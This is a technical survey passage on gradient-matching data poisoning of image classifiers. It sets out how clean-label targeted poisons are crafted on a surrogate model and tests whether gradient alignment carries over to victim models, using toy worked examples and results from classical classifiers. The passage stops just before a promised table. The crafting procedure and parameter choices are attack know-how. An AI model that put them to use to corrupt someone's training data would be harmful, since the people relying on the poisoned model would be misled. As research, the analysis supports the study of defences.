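# Gradient alignment across models and the transfer of gradient-matching poisons

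## Gradient-matching poisons and the two meanings of gradient alignment

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone plants altered examples in a machine learning model's training data so that the trained model makes a mistake the attacker chose. Gradient matching is one way to make these examples. The attacker uses their own model to calculate which change to its internal numbers would produce the mistake, then alters a small set of training images until learning from them shifts those numbers in nearly the same direction. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) developed the method for attacks on image classifiers in *Witches' Brew*. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, calls it a state-of-the-art targeted attack, and *SAGE* (2026), a proposal for cleaning poisoned training sets, includes it among its test cases.

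The poisoned images often work on models that the attacker never had access to, with different parameters or even a different architecture. The usual explanation is that "gradient alignment" carries over from the attacker's model to the other one. But researchers use that phrase for two different measurements, and evidence about one is not enough to draw conclusions about the other.

### Training and how to corrupt it

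A neural network that classifies images turns the pixel values of a picture into a score for each possible label. Its parameters, also called weights, determine the scores, and a modern image network has millions of them. Training starts from random weights and corrects them in small steps. A loss function measures how badly the network does on an example: the loss is near zero when the network puts almost all its confidence on the correct label, and large when it favours a wrong one. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose. Taken together, the entries form an arrow that points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent steps the opposite way:

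$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_k)$$

Here $\theta_k$ is all the parameters after $k$ steps, $\mathcal{L}$ is the average loss on the training examples, and $\alpha$ is the step size. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples (128 images in the experiments of Geiping and colleagues), and training makes many passes, called epochs, through the whole training set.

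Anyone who supplies some of the training examples influences every training step that uses them. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, treat manipulating the training gradients as the way all poisoning works, whatever the attacker's aim.

A poisoning attack that lowers accuracy on everything will be caught by ordinary accuracy checks. Targeted poisoning is harder to notice. The attacker picks one input, the target, and one wrong label for it, the adversarial label, and wants the model to behave normally everywhere else. An attacker who controlled the labels could easily do this by adding the target to the training set under the adversarial label and letting the network memorise it. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) studies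 the harder case in which someone else assigns the labels. For example, a retailer who wants a spam filter to catch a competitor's email cannot edit that email, but can send messages to an organisation and wait for them to end up in the filter's training data.

These poisons are "clean-label", meaning that a person checking them would agree with each label. In one example from Geiping and colleagues, the poisons are correctly labelled photographs of Labrador retrievers with changes that are hard to see. A network trained on them classifies one particular photograph of an otter as a Labrador.

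The attacker crafts the poisons on a surrogate, a model they have trained or downloaded, and someone else then trains the victim on data that include the poisons. In the basic threat model of Geiping and colleagues, the attacker knows the victim's architecture (its layer design) but not its random starting weights, the random order of its batches, or the random crops and flips applied to its training images. The budget, the share of the training set that the attacker may alter, is usually below 1%. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, a 1% budget is 500 images. No pixel may change by more than the perturbation bound $\varepsilon$, typically 16 or less on a scale from 0 to 255. The attack succeeds only if the victim gives the target the adversarial label, not just any wrong label.

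### The attacker's problem, in two layers

Write $F(x,\theta)$ for the network's output on image $x$, $x^t$ for the target, $y^{\text{adv}}$ for the adversarial label and $\Delta_i$ for the change to the $i$-th of $N$ training images. The attacker then wants to solve

$$\min_{\Delta \in \mathcal{C}} \; \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t,\theta_\Delta),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big) \quad \text{where } \theta_\Delta \text{ is the } \theta \text{ that minimises} \quad \frac{\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_1+\Delta_1,\theta),\,y_1\big)+\dots+\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_N+\Delta_N,\theta),\,y_N\big)}{N}$$

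The right-hand part is ordinary training, which finds weights with a low loss on the data, including the poisons. In the left-hand part, the attacker chooses the changes so that those weights also have a low adversarial loss, which is the loss on the target with its adversarial label. The set $\mathcal{C}$ contains the permitted changes, which are zero for all but $P$ images and never above $\varepsilon$. The training problem is nested inside the attacker's because every candidate set of poisons has its own training run and final weights.

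To improve a poison, the attacker has to know how changing one pixel would change the final weights. For simple models, the attacker can calculate this by differentiating the condition that the gradient of the training loss is zero at the end of training. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) explains that the calculation inverts a matrix of second derivatives with a row and a column for every parameter. The running time grows with the cube of the number of parameters and the memory with the square. For ten million parameters, the matrix would have a hundred trillion entries. Some methods avoid writing out the matrix, but they still need training to reach the minimum of the loss almost exactly, which is impractical for a deep network.

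Muñoz-González and colleagues instead treated training as a finite chain of steps and differentiated back through it. To avoid storing every intermediate set of weights, they ran the training steps in reverse and recomputed the weights along the way. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) report in *MetaPoison* that the approach compromises simple models but fails on deep ones. Even with unlimited computing, the attacker can't predict the victim's random starting weights and batch order, so poisons optimized perfectly for one training run would still be optimized for a different run from the victim's.

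Two shortcuts came before gradient matching. In one, Shafahi and colleagues altered a poison until its representation in the network's next-to-last layer nearly matched the target's. When they retrained only the final layer, one poison was enough in all 1,099 trials. When they retrained every layer, the early layers changed, and the poison's representation moved back among those of its own class while the target's did not. Geiping and colleagues later used the same objective in their own crafting procedure against ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. It succeeded 1.25% of the time, compared with 90% for gradient matching.

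Huang and colleagues kept the nested problem but looked only two training steps ahead, averaging over 24 surrogates at different stages of training. They needed that many because poisons made with a single surrogate overfitted to its weights at that epoch and failed to steer new networks. The method works on networks trained from scratch, but according to Geiping and colleagues, crafting the poisons takes as much computation as nearly 8,900 epochs of ordinary training. They estimated that crafting poisons for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, would take more than 500 days on one graphics processor, while gradient matching took under four hours.

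### Copying a gradient

Gradient matching starts from the attack that clean labels rule out. If the target sat in the training set under its adversarial label, training would include its gradient, and each step would lower the adversarial loss directly. The attacker cannot insert the image. They can, however, look for permitted images that produce nearly the same gradient. Call the two gradients

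$$g_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t,\theta),y^{\text{adv}}\big), \qquad g_{\text{poi}}(\Delta,\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),y_i\big)$$

The adversarial gradient $g_{\text{adv}}$ is computed on the target with its wrong label, and the poison gradient $g_{\text{poi}}$ on the poisoned images with their correct labels. If the average poison gradient equalled the adversarial gradient at all the weights the victim passes through, training on the poisons would amount to training on the mislabelled target.

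No fixed set of images can do that. Gradients change greatly in size as training proceeds, and a match in size at one stage would be a mismatch at another. Geiping and colleagues therefore gave up on size and kept direction. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed, and doubling the length of either vector leaves it unchanged. They also gave up on matching at every $\theta$. They took one trained, clean surrogate, froze its weights and minimised the matching loss:

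$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta,\theta) = 1 - \frac{\langle g_{\text{adv}}(\theta),\, g_{\text{poi}}(\Delta,\theta)\rangle}{\|g_{\text{adv}}(\theta)\|\;\|g_{\text{poi}}(\Delta,\theta)\|}$$

A matching loss of 0.3 means a cosine of 0.7. Cosine is a practical choice, but Geiping and colleagues found that on small, thin networks, matching the full gradients, including their magnitude, could make a stronger attack.

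To craft the poisons, the attacker picks $P$ training images that already carry the adversarial label (Labradors, if the otter is to be classified as a Labrador) and adds a random change to each, within the bound. At every step, they shift, crop or flip the images at random, as the victim's training will, and compute the matching loss on the frozen surrogate. They differentiate the loss with respect to the pixels, adjust the pixels to lower it, and trim any change that exceeds $\varepsilon$. Geiping and colleagues ran 250 such steps from each of eight random starts and kept the set of poisons with the lowest matching loss. Only the poisoned images enter the calculation, so the amount of computation depends on the budget rather than on the size of the dataset. The attacker can use a surrogate downloaded from a public library.

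Geiping and colleagues prove that the victim's training steps lower the adversarial loss as long as they are short enough and stay aligned with the adversarial gradient. Crafting the poisons ensures this alignment only at the surrogate's weights.

### One phrase, two cosines

The cosine in the matching loss is the poison–target alignment. It compares the gradients of different images with respect to the same model's parameters. Batch alignment replaces the poison gradient with the gradient of a whole training batch. The difference matters because victims train mostly on clean images, and at a 1% budget, a batch of 128 images contains about 1.3 poisons on average.

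Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, use "gradient alignment" for something else. They take one input, two models, and the gradient of each model's loss with respect to the input:

$$R(x,y) = \frac{\nabla_x \hat{\ell}^{\top}\, \nabla_x \ell}{\|\nabla_x \hat{\ell}\|\;\|\nabla_x \ell\|}$$

The hat marks the surrogate and the plain symbol the victim. This cosine, the input-gradient alignment, measures whether the same pixel changes would raise the loss of both models. Demontis and colleagues derive it as a factor in how much of an attack's effect on the surrogate survives on the victim. They first consider an attacker who alters an input after training. For poisoning, they keep the cosine but use a trained model's loss on clean held-out data, viewed as a function of the poisoned input.

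The two cosines compare different kinds of vectors. An input gradient has one entry per pixel (784 for the handwritten digits that Demontis and colleagues used), so its length is the same for every model that takes the same image. A parameter gradient has one entry per weight. ResNet-18 has more than eleven million weights and MobileNet-V2, a compact network for phones, has fewer than four million, so the cosine between their parameter gradients is undefined. Muñoz-González and colleagues had already noted that a surrogate's parameters may belong to a different vector space from the victim's. The comparison is a problem even for two copies of one architecture, because the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. After two independent training runs, the thousandth weight of one copy need not correspond to the thousandth weight of the other.

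For poison–target alignment, "alignment transfers" must refer to two separate numbers. Let $\theta_S$ be the surrogate's weights and $\theta_V$ the victim's at some moment in its training. The attacker makes $1-\mathcal{B}(\Delta,\theta_S)$ high. Alignment has transferred if $1-\mathcal{B}(\Delta,\theta_V)$, computed on the victim with the same poisons, is also high. The attacker normally cannot compute this second number without $\theta_V$, but a researcher who trains both models can. A high attack success rate is only indirect evidence of transfer, because it measures the outcome of training, not the alignment during training.

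Geiping and colleagues mix the two meanings in an appendix remark on the transfer of gradient alignment between parameters and architectures. They cite Demontis and colleagues, whose measure compares two networks, and Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), whose measure compares two inputs within a single network. The latter paper, *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, defines the similarity of two inputs by how much a training step on one would change the network's output on the other, which is similar to poison–target alignment. Neither measure is a poison–target cosine computed on a surrogate and then again on a victim.

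### What the cases have to answer

Without a perturbation bound, the attacker could turn a poison into an exact copy of the target, and the two gradients would coincide on every network, at any weights. This is not guaranteed when a Labrador image may change by only 16 intensity levels per pixel. Huang and colleagues saw overfitting with a single surrogate, which is a reason to doubt that a high cosine on one network carries over to another.

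Geiping and colleagues assume that the surrogate's value predicts the victim's when they keep the restart with the lowest matching loss. Attack success varies widely between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran 900 gradient-matching attacks on CIFAR-10 and tested each on eight newly initialised victims. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks succeeded against all eight victims and 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time. If the matching loss is a good predictor, it should distinguish these groups before anyone trains a victim.

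It also matters how alignment changes as the victim trains, because the surrogate is a finished model while the victim starts from random weights. With batches of 128 and the 40 epochs that Geiping and colleagues used, a victim on CIFAR-10 takes more than 15,000 steps, and the poisons have to push in roughly the right direction for enough of them.

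## A worked example: one poison measured on three small models

A poison crafted on a surrogate can also push a victim with different parameters in the right direction, and models small enough to work out by hand show one way this can happen. If a model has a single output, the poison–target alignment depends on the model only through a number that measures how similarly it treats the poison and target inputs. Two models that treat the same inputs as similar therefore give a poison about the same alignment, even if one has three times as many parameters. The models below have two or six parameters and made-up weights, so they illustrate the mechanism but are not evidence about deep networks.

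### From gradients to similarity

Take a model whose output $f(x)$ is positive for one class and negative for the other, and write the labels $y$ as $+1$ and $-1$. A standard loss for such a model is $\log(1+e^{-y f(x)})$. By the chain rule, its parameter gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,y\,\sigma\big(-y f(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta f(x), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, use this gradient for the case where $f$ is linear. The factor $\sigma$ lies between 0 and 1, and is close to 0 when the model is already confident in the correct label. Everything in front of $\nabla_\theta f(x)$ is a single number, which can stretch, shrink or reverse the gradient of $f$ but cannot turn it in a new direction. The cosine ignores length, so only the signs of the labels remain:

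$$\cos(g_{\text{adv}}, g_{\text{poi}}) = y^{\text{adv}}\,y\;\frac{K(x^t,x)}{\sqrt{K(x^t,x^t)\,K(x,x)}}, \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')$$

The fraction is the similarity Charpiat and colleagues defined in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*. The smallest parameter change that raises the output on $x$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ changes the output on $x'$ by about $\varepsilon K(x,x')/K(x,x)$.

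In a fully connected network, each entry of $\nabla_\theta f(x)$ is one unit's activation multiplied by the effect that the unit it feeds has on the output. Two inputs are therefore similar when they activate the same units and those activations affect the output in the same way. $K$ is a single number whatever the size of the network, so its values on two architectures can be compared even though the cosine between their parameter gradients is undefined.

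A poison carries the adversarial label, so $y = y^{\text{adv}}$ and its alignment equals its similarity to the target. A clean example of the target's true class has the opposite label, so its alignment is minus its similarity. Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019) explain in *Stiffness* that a small step of size $\varepsilon$ on one example changes the loss on another by about $-\varepsilon$ times the inner product of their gradients. A step on a similar poison therefore lowers the adversarial loss, while a step on a similar clean example of the true class raises it. This fits the negative batch alignment that Geiping and colleagues measured on a clean ResNet-18 after the first phase of training.

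The sign argument covers one step of training, and an example's effect over a whole run can be different. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so two images with the same label always have gradients with a non-negative inner product, and every 7 appears to help the model recognise a given 7. When Koh and Liang also accounted for the effect of the rest of the training set, many images with the same label turned out to be harmful, meaning that removing one would have lowered the loss on the test image. A clean otter can therefore work against the attacker at one step and still leave the target easier to misclassify at the end of training.

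### The same poison on three models

Let the target be $x^t = (1, 0)$ and the poison be $x = (0.6, 0.8)$, with the adversarial label. The simplest model is linear, $f(x) = w\cdot x$. Its gradient with respect to $w$ is the input, so $K(x,x') = x\cdot x'$. Both points have length 1, so the alignment is their dot product, $1\times0.6 + 0\times0.8 = 0.60$, for any weights.

Next take a two-layer linear model, $f(x) = a\cdot Wx$, where the matrix $W$ transforms the input and the vector $a$ combines the results. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, give its similarity:

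$$K(x,x') = |a|^2\,x\cdot x' + Wx\cdot Wx'$$

Let $a = (1,1)$, so $|a|^2 = 2$, and let $W = \mathrm{diag}(2,1)$. The model has six parameters, two in $a$ and four in $W$. The gradient of $f$ is $(2, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0)$ at the target and $(1.2, 0.8, 0.6, 0.8, 0.6, 0.8)$ at the poison. Their inner product is 3.6 and their squared lengths are 6 and 4.08, so the alignment is $3.6/\sqrt{6\times4.08} = 0.73$.

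With $W = \mathrm{diag}(1,3)$ the same calculation gives $1.8/\sqrt{3\times8.12} = 0.36$. This matrix stretches the second coordinate, where the poison and the target differ, while $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ stretches the first, which they share. An attacker using the linear model as surrogate would measure a matching loss of 0.40, but the same poison has a loss of 0.27 on the two-layer model with $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ and 0.64 on the one with $\mathrm{diag}(1,3)$.

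Now take a pair that is barely aligned, with target $(1, 0.2)$ and poison $(-0.1, 1)$. On the linear model the alignment is 0.10. On a two-layer model with $W = \mathrm{diag}(3, 0.5)$ it is −0.13, so training on the poison there would raise the adversarial loss. Both pairs on all four models give:

| Model | Target (1, 0), poison (0.6, 0.8) | Target (1, 0.2), poison (−0.1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.60 | 0.10 |
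| Two-layer, $W = \mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Two-layer, $W = \mathrm{diag}(1,3)$ | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Two-layer, $W = \mathrm{diag}(3,0.5)$ | 0.86 | −0.13 |

The weak pair changes sign because its small positive value is the sum of two contributions that partly cancel. On the linear model, the first coordinate contributes −0.1 to the inner product and the second contributes +0.2. The matrix $\mathrm{diag}(3,0.5)$ multiplies the first contribution by 11 and the second by 2.25, which gives −1.1 and +0.45. The strong pair has no negative contribution, so stretching the coordinates changes its value but cannot reverse its sign, though a matrix that mixes the coordinates could.

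### Why two networks might share a similarity

The matrices above are arbitrary, but training can produce similar ones. Atanasov and colleagues worked out the similarity that a linear network with $L$ layers ends up with when training starts from small weights and the correct output is proportional to $\beta\cdot x$, for some unit vector $\beta$:

$$K(x,x') \;\propto\; x\cdot x' + (L-1)\,(\beta\cdot x)(\beta\cdot x')$$

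The second term stretches the similarity along $\beta$, the direction that matters for the task. If the task depends only on the first coordinate, $\beta = (1,0)$, and a two-layer network gives the strong pair an alignment of 0.73, the same as with $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$. Three layers give 0.79 and ten layers 0.92. The amount of stretching depends on the depth, but its direction comes from the task, which the surrogate and victim normally share. This is a reason to expect alignment to carry over even between architectures. The weak pair's alignment carries over less well, falling from 0.10 with one layer to zero with two and −0.06 with three.

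As the layers of a nonlinear, fully connected network become infinitely wide, $K$, known as the neural tangent kernel, converges to a fixed function that depends only on the number of layers and stays the same during training. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) credits this result to Jacot and colleagues. In this idealised limit, two networks of equal depth give every poison the same similarity to the target, whatever their random starting weights. For unequal depths, *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) points out that the kernel at each depth is a fairly simple function of the kernel one layer shallower, and suggests that this could explain why attacks on inputs at test time transfer across architectures. The paper's experiments used two-layer networks.

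Real networks have finite width, and their kernels change during training. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020) reports that the kernel changes rapidly at the start and outperforms the initial kernel by a factor of three within three or four epochs. Atanasov and colleagues found that on whitened data, whose inputs vary equally in all directions, the kernel reaches its final shape before the loss falls much and then grows only in overall size, so alignments would settle early too. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the shape kept changing while the loss fell. A victim's alignment can therefore take many values before it reaches the one predicted from a fully trained surrogate.

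The attacker may not need the matching loss to have equal values on the surrogate and the victim. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, assumes only that the relative influence of training examples on one another, such as their ranking, stays fairly stable during training. If the ranking of candidate poisons also held between the surrogate and the victim, the attacker would still pick the best candidate, even if the matching loss did not accurately predict how well it would work.

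Measurements on deep networks give some support to the idea of a shared similarity. Fort and colleagues computed cosines between the loss gradients of correctly labelled images on ResNet-20, a 20-layer network trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The cosines were highest within a class and higher than usual between related classes, although the training labels did not indicate which classes were related. Another architecture trained on the same labels could well learn the same relations. But the cosines shrank towards zero as the network overfitted, even within a class.

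Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote five question-answering benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true/false or multiple choice, and computed gradient cosines separately on eight language models from four families. After a noise correction, sets with the same type of answer format but different questions had a cosine near 0.4, while sets with the same questions but different types of format had a cosine near zero. This pattern held on every model. However, these are averages over many pairs of examples, and an attacker depends on one particular target.

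Agreement is less likely between very different designs. Convolutional networks apply the same weights at every position in an image, so each weight's gradient sums contributions from all positions. Charpiat and colleagues show that any such sharing of weights carries over into the similarity. *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) finds that the internal representations of convolutional networks and Transformers, which use attention instead of convolution, resemble each other less than those of networks within the same family. Activations are only one ingredient of $K$, so this is indirect evidence that alignment transfers less well between the families.

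A surrogate can match the victim's outputs on every input and still give a different gradient alignment. The two-layer model with $a = (1,1)$ and $W = \mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ computes $2x_1 + x_2$, as does the model with $a = (2,1)$ and $W = I$, but the strong pair has an alignment of 0.73 on one and 0.60 on the other. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) reports something similar in practice. Training a surrogate to imitate the outputs of a structurally different model brought the outputs closer but hardly improved the surrogate's estimates of which training examples mattered.

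### More classes and more poisons

With several classes, the network has one score $z_c$ for each class $c$, and the number $K$ becomes a matrix:

$$\langle g_{\text{adv}}, g_{\text{poi}}\rangle = r_t^{\top} K(x^t,x)\, r_x, \qquad K_{cc'}(x^t,x) = \nabla_\theta z_c(x^t)\cdot\nabla_\theta z_{c'}(x)$$

Here $r$ is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the label, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Suppose the matrix is a positive multiple of the identity and the network is confident that the target is an otter. With the adversarial label Labrador, $r_t$ is about $+1$ for otter and $-1$ for Labrador. As in the two-class case, a Labrador poison has a positive inner product and a clean otter a negative one. A clean toaster contributes in proportion to the network's probability that it is an otter minus its probability that it is a Labrador, and this difference can have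 either sign. The vectors $r$ also no longer cancel out of the cosine, so the alignment depends on the network's predictions as well as its similarities.

The attacker matches the sum of all the poison gradients, and the sum can be much better aligned than any single poison. Suppose $P$ poisons have gradients of equal length, each with cosine $s$ to the adversarial gradient and cosine $c$ to every other poison gradient. Charpiat and colleagues' formula for the length of an average gradient then gives the alignment of the sum:

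$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{c + (1-c)/P}}$$

With 500 poisons at $s = 0.10$, the sum has an alignment of 0.91 if the poisons have little in common beyond their slight pull towards the target ($c = 0.01$), but only 0.20 if they resemble one another more ($c = 0.25$). Differences between models that affect each poison in its own way tend to average out in the sum, but a difference that affects all the poisons alike does not. If such a difference makes $s$ negative for every poison, the sum points strongly away from the target.

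As few as two poisons can cancel each other's errors. If we add $(0.6, -0.8)$ to the earlier poison $(0.6, 0.8)$ with equal weight, the second coordinates cancel, and the sum has an alignment of exactly 1 with the target $(1,0)$ on the linear model and on both two-layer models. But the loss weights the poisons unequally, because the factor $\sigma$ is larger for examples that the model gets wrong. Both two-layer models give the target a positive output, so the adversarial label is $-1$. With $W = \mathrm{diag}(2,1)$, the earlier poison has weight 0.88 and the new one has weight 0.60, and the alignment is 0.98. With $W = \mathrm{diag}(1,3)$, the model already labels the new poison correctly, so the weights are 0.95 and 0.14, and the alignment falls to 0.47.

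## Classical classifiers: alignment between surrogate and victim

The small models showed how alignment could carry over from one model to another. Demontis and colleagues tested a related idea on real data, using classifiers simple enough for an attacker to calculate how a poison changes the trained weights. Pairs of models with more closely aligned input gradients produced more similar poisons. Poisons transferred between these pairs also did somewhat more damage, but this relationship was weak. Neither relationship involves the cosine that gradient matching optimises.

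### Why the cosine should predict damage

The derivation is easiest for an attack at test time, when the attacker alters an input to a finished model. Suppose the attacker may add a perturbation of length $d$ to an image $x$ and wants to raise the loss. For small changes the loss is roughly linear, so the best perturbation on the surrogate points along the surrogate's own gradient: $\hat\delta = d\,\nabla_x\hat\ell\,/\,\|\nabla_x\hat\ell\|$. On the victim, the same perturbation raises the loss by about

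$$\hat\delta^{\top}\nabla_x\ell \;=\; d\;\|\nabla_x\ell\|\;R(x,y)$$

The attacker's limit sets $d$, and the gradient norm $\|\nabla_x\ell\|$ measures how sensitive the victim is to changes in the input. $R$ is the input-gradient alignment. It would be 1 if the attacker had the victim itself, so it is the share of a direct attack's effect that a transferred attack achieves. At an alignment of 0.6, a transferred perturbation does 60% of the damage of a direct one. If the limit applies to each pixel instead of to total length, the best perturbation moves every pixel by the full amount, following the sign of the gradient, and the share becomes a slightly different measure of agreement between the two gradients.

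For poisoning, the loss that matters is the trained model's loss on clean held-out data, $L_{\text{val}}$, and a pixel of the poison can affect it only through the weights. Changing the pixel disturbs the zero training gradient at the end of training, and retraining moves the weights until the gradient is zero again. Differentiating that condition gives the size of the move, and the chain rule then gives

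$$\nabla_x L_{\text{val}} = -\,\big(\nabla_x\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta^2 \mathcal{L}\big)^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}}$$

The terms of the formula, from right to left, are the effect of the weights on the held-out loss, the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives, and the effect of each pixel on the training gradient. The inverse matrix converts a change in the training gradient into a change in the weights. Demontis and colleagues evaluate the formula on the surrogate and on the victim and use the cosine between the two results as the alignment for poisoning. The rest of the argument is the same as for test-time attacks.

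### Experiments on digits and faces

The main experiment used handwritten 8s and 9s. In each of ten random splits of the data, the classifiers had 500 training images, with another 1,000 to calculate the attack and 1,000 to test it. The attacker added up to 125 poisons, or 20% of the enlarged training set, which is far above the usual budgets of gradient matching.

Demontis and colleagues crafted poisons on four types of classifier. Linear support vector machines (SVMs), logistic regression and ridge classifiers all separate the classes with a flat boundary but penalise errors differently. The fourth type, an SVM with a radial basis function kernel, can separate them with a curved boundary. The researchers trained a weakly and a strongly regularised version of each type. Regularisation is a penalty that keeps the weights small and the learned function smooth. The victims were these eight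 models, two random forests, two fully connected neural networks and a convolutional network.

The random forests could not be surrogates because they have no gradient. Demontis and colleagues considered an efficient attack of this kind for neural networks an open problem, because the attack has to differentiate through training and the training loss has no single minimum.

A second experiment used photographs of the six people with the most pictures in a public collection of faces. The classifiers had to distinguish the most photographed person from the other five. Each of the ten splits had 300 training images.

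The alignment tests cover all 64 surrogate-victim pairs of the eight classical models. For each pair, Demontis and colleagues compared the average alignment with two outcomes. The first was the similarity between the perturbations crafted on the surrogate and those crafted directly on the victim. The second was a damage ratio, the victim's test error under the transferred attack divided by its error under the direct attack. They ran the same comparison for test-time attacks, on the digits and on a set of Android apps to be classified as malware or legitimate. The table gives the correlation of alignment with each outcome.

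| Attack | Data | Similarity of perturbations | Damage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test time | Digits | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Test time | Android apps | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Poisoning | Digits | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Poisoning | Faces | 0.45 | 0.31 |

The theory predicts the transfer of test-time attacks very well on the digits and fairly well on the apps, but it is much less accurate for poisoning. A correlation of 0.31 means that alignment accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the damage ratio. Rank correlations are even lower, at 0.21 on digits and 0.19 on faces, so for two surrogate–victim pairs picked at random, the one with the higher alignment also has the higher damage ratio only about 60% of the time.

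The relationship is still unlikely to be due to chance. For the similarity of perturbations, the p-values were below 0.0001 on digits and below 0.01 on faces. For the damage ratio, they were 0.01 and 0.02 on digits and 0.01 and 0.03 on faces, depending on the type of correlation. However, the 64 pairs are combinations of the same eight models, so they are not independent, and the p-values may be too low.

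The damage ratio is also a crude measure, because it includes errors that the victim makes without any attack. With a 10% budget on the digits, the strongly regularised linear SVM had an error of 4% without poisons, 7% under the direct attack and 5% under poisons from the weakly regularised one. The damage ratio is therefore 0.71, although the transferred poisons caused only a third as many extra errors as the direct attack. Including the errors made without an attack probably hides part of the relationship between alignment and damage.

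### Which surrogates worked

Strongly regularised surrogates produced the most transferable test-time attacks. For poisoning, the best surrogate usually had about the same strength of regularisation as the victim, which Demontis and colleagues attribute to better gradient alignment. With a 20% poisoning budget on the digit data, poisons from a strongly regularised logistic classifier raised the error of the strongly regularised linear SVM from 4% to 26%, while poisons from a weakly regularised logistic classifier raised it only to 7%. Against the weakly regularised kernel SVM, the error was 4% with poisons from the strongly regularised logistic classifier and 13% with poisons from the weakly regularised one.

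The rule has exceptions. Strongly regularised logistic and ridge surrogates worked well against all the linear victims, including weakly regularised ones. On the faces, the average transfer rate hardly depended on regularisation. Demontis and colleagues compared the weakly and strongly regularised versions of each surrogate across the ten splits at a 20% budget. On the digits, all four p-values were below 0.01, but on the faces they were 0.75 for the linear SVM, 0.75 for ridge, 0.21 for logistic regression and 0.11 for the kernel SVM. Demontis and colleagues suggest that the small training sets explain the face result. The face experiment gives little help in choosing a surrogate.

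An attacker who knows nothing about the victim cannot calculate the alignment, because one of the two gradients comes from the victim. Demontis and colleagues acknowledge this and instead advise attackers to find out how strongly the victim is regularised and train a similar surrogate.

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer-based Adversarial Poisoning Attacks for Online (MIMO-)Deep Receviers*, also rely on the theory to choose a surrogate. They attack neural networks that decode radio signals and keep retraining on new signals, and argue that a generic network will be better aligned with unknown receivers than a specialised one. But they craft each poison to raise the surrogate's loss on the poisoned signal, and their objective does not include the effect of retraining. The formula they cite therefore bounds the victim's loss on that signal, but not its loss on later signals after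 it has retrained on the poison.

### Where the linear approximation fails

Under the linear approximation, a transferred attack can at best equal a direct one, because the cosine can't exceed 1. Some transferred poisons nevertheless did better than the direct attack. With a 20% budget on the digits, the direct attack raised the error of the strongly regularised linear SVM to 9%, while poisons from the logistic surrogate raised it to 26%. Against the weakly regularised linear SVM, the direct attack reached 34% and poisons from the strongly regularised ridge classifier reached 41%.

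Demontis and colleagues explain that a smoother surrogate can lead the search to better poisons, while a direct attack gets stuck at a poor local optimum. This is plausible, but it means search quality matters as well as alignment. Poisons also move far from their starting points, so a gradient measured at the unaltered image may no longer point the right way by the end. Those crafted on strongly regularised models, for example, were visibly altered digits.

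Recent work on test-time attacks shows the same weakness. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) examines the common practice of randomly resizing the image while crafting an attack, which helps transfer for some images and harms it for others. Alignment at the original image did not identify the images whose outcome changed in any of eight surrogate–victim pairs. Tracking alignment at every step of the attack gave a different result.

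*Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) found no significant relationship between alignment and transferred damage across a handful of small models (rank correlation 0.20, p = 0.70). This is weak evidence against the theory, since the paper attributes the difference in damage it examined to how one surrogate was fitted.

### Neural networks

Demontis and colleagues used neural networks only as victims and did not include them in the 64 pairs, so only the increase in their error is known. On the digits, even a 20% budget had a modest effect. The most damaging surrogate, the weakly regularised linear SVM, raised the networks' error from 4% to between 10% and 12%, while the strongly regularised logistic and ridge surrogates had almost no effect. Demontis and colleagues suggest that a large network can memorise the odd-looking poisons without changing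 how it classifies other images. On the faces, the strongly regularised logistic surrogate roughly doubled the error of the two fully connected networks, from 16% and 17% to 33%. Whether poisons transfer from a linear surrogate to a neural network therefore depends heavily on the data.

Muñoz-González and colleagues found that poisons transfer between very simple networks. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, later crafted poisons directly on neural networks, again to lower overall accuracy. They used the full set of handwritten digits and a 3% budget, and tested each set of poisons on all three of their models. The figures below show the accuracy lost in percentage points.

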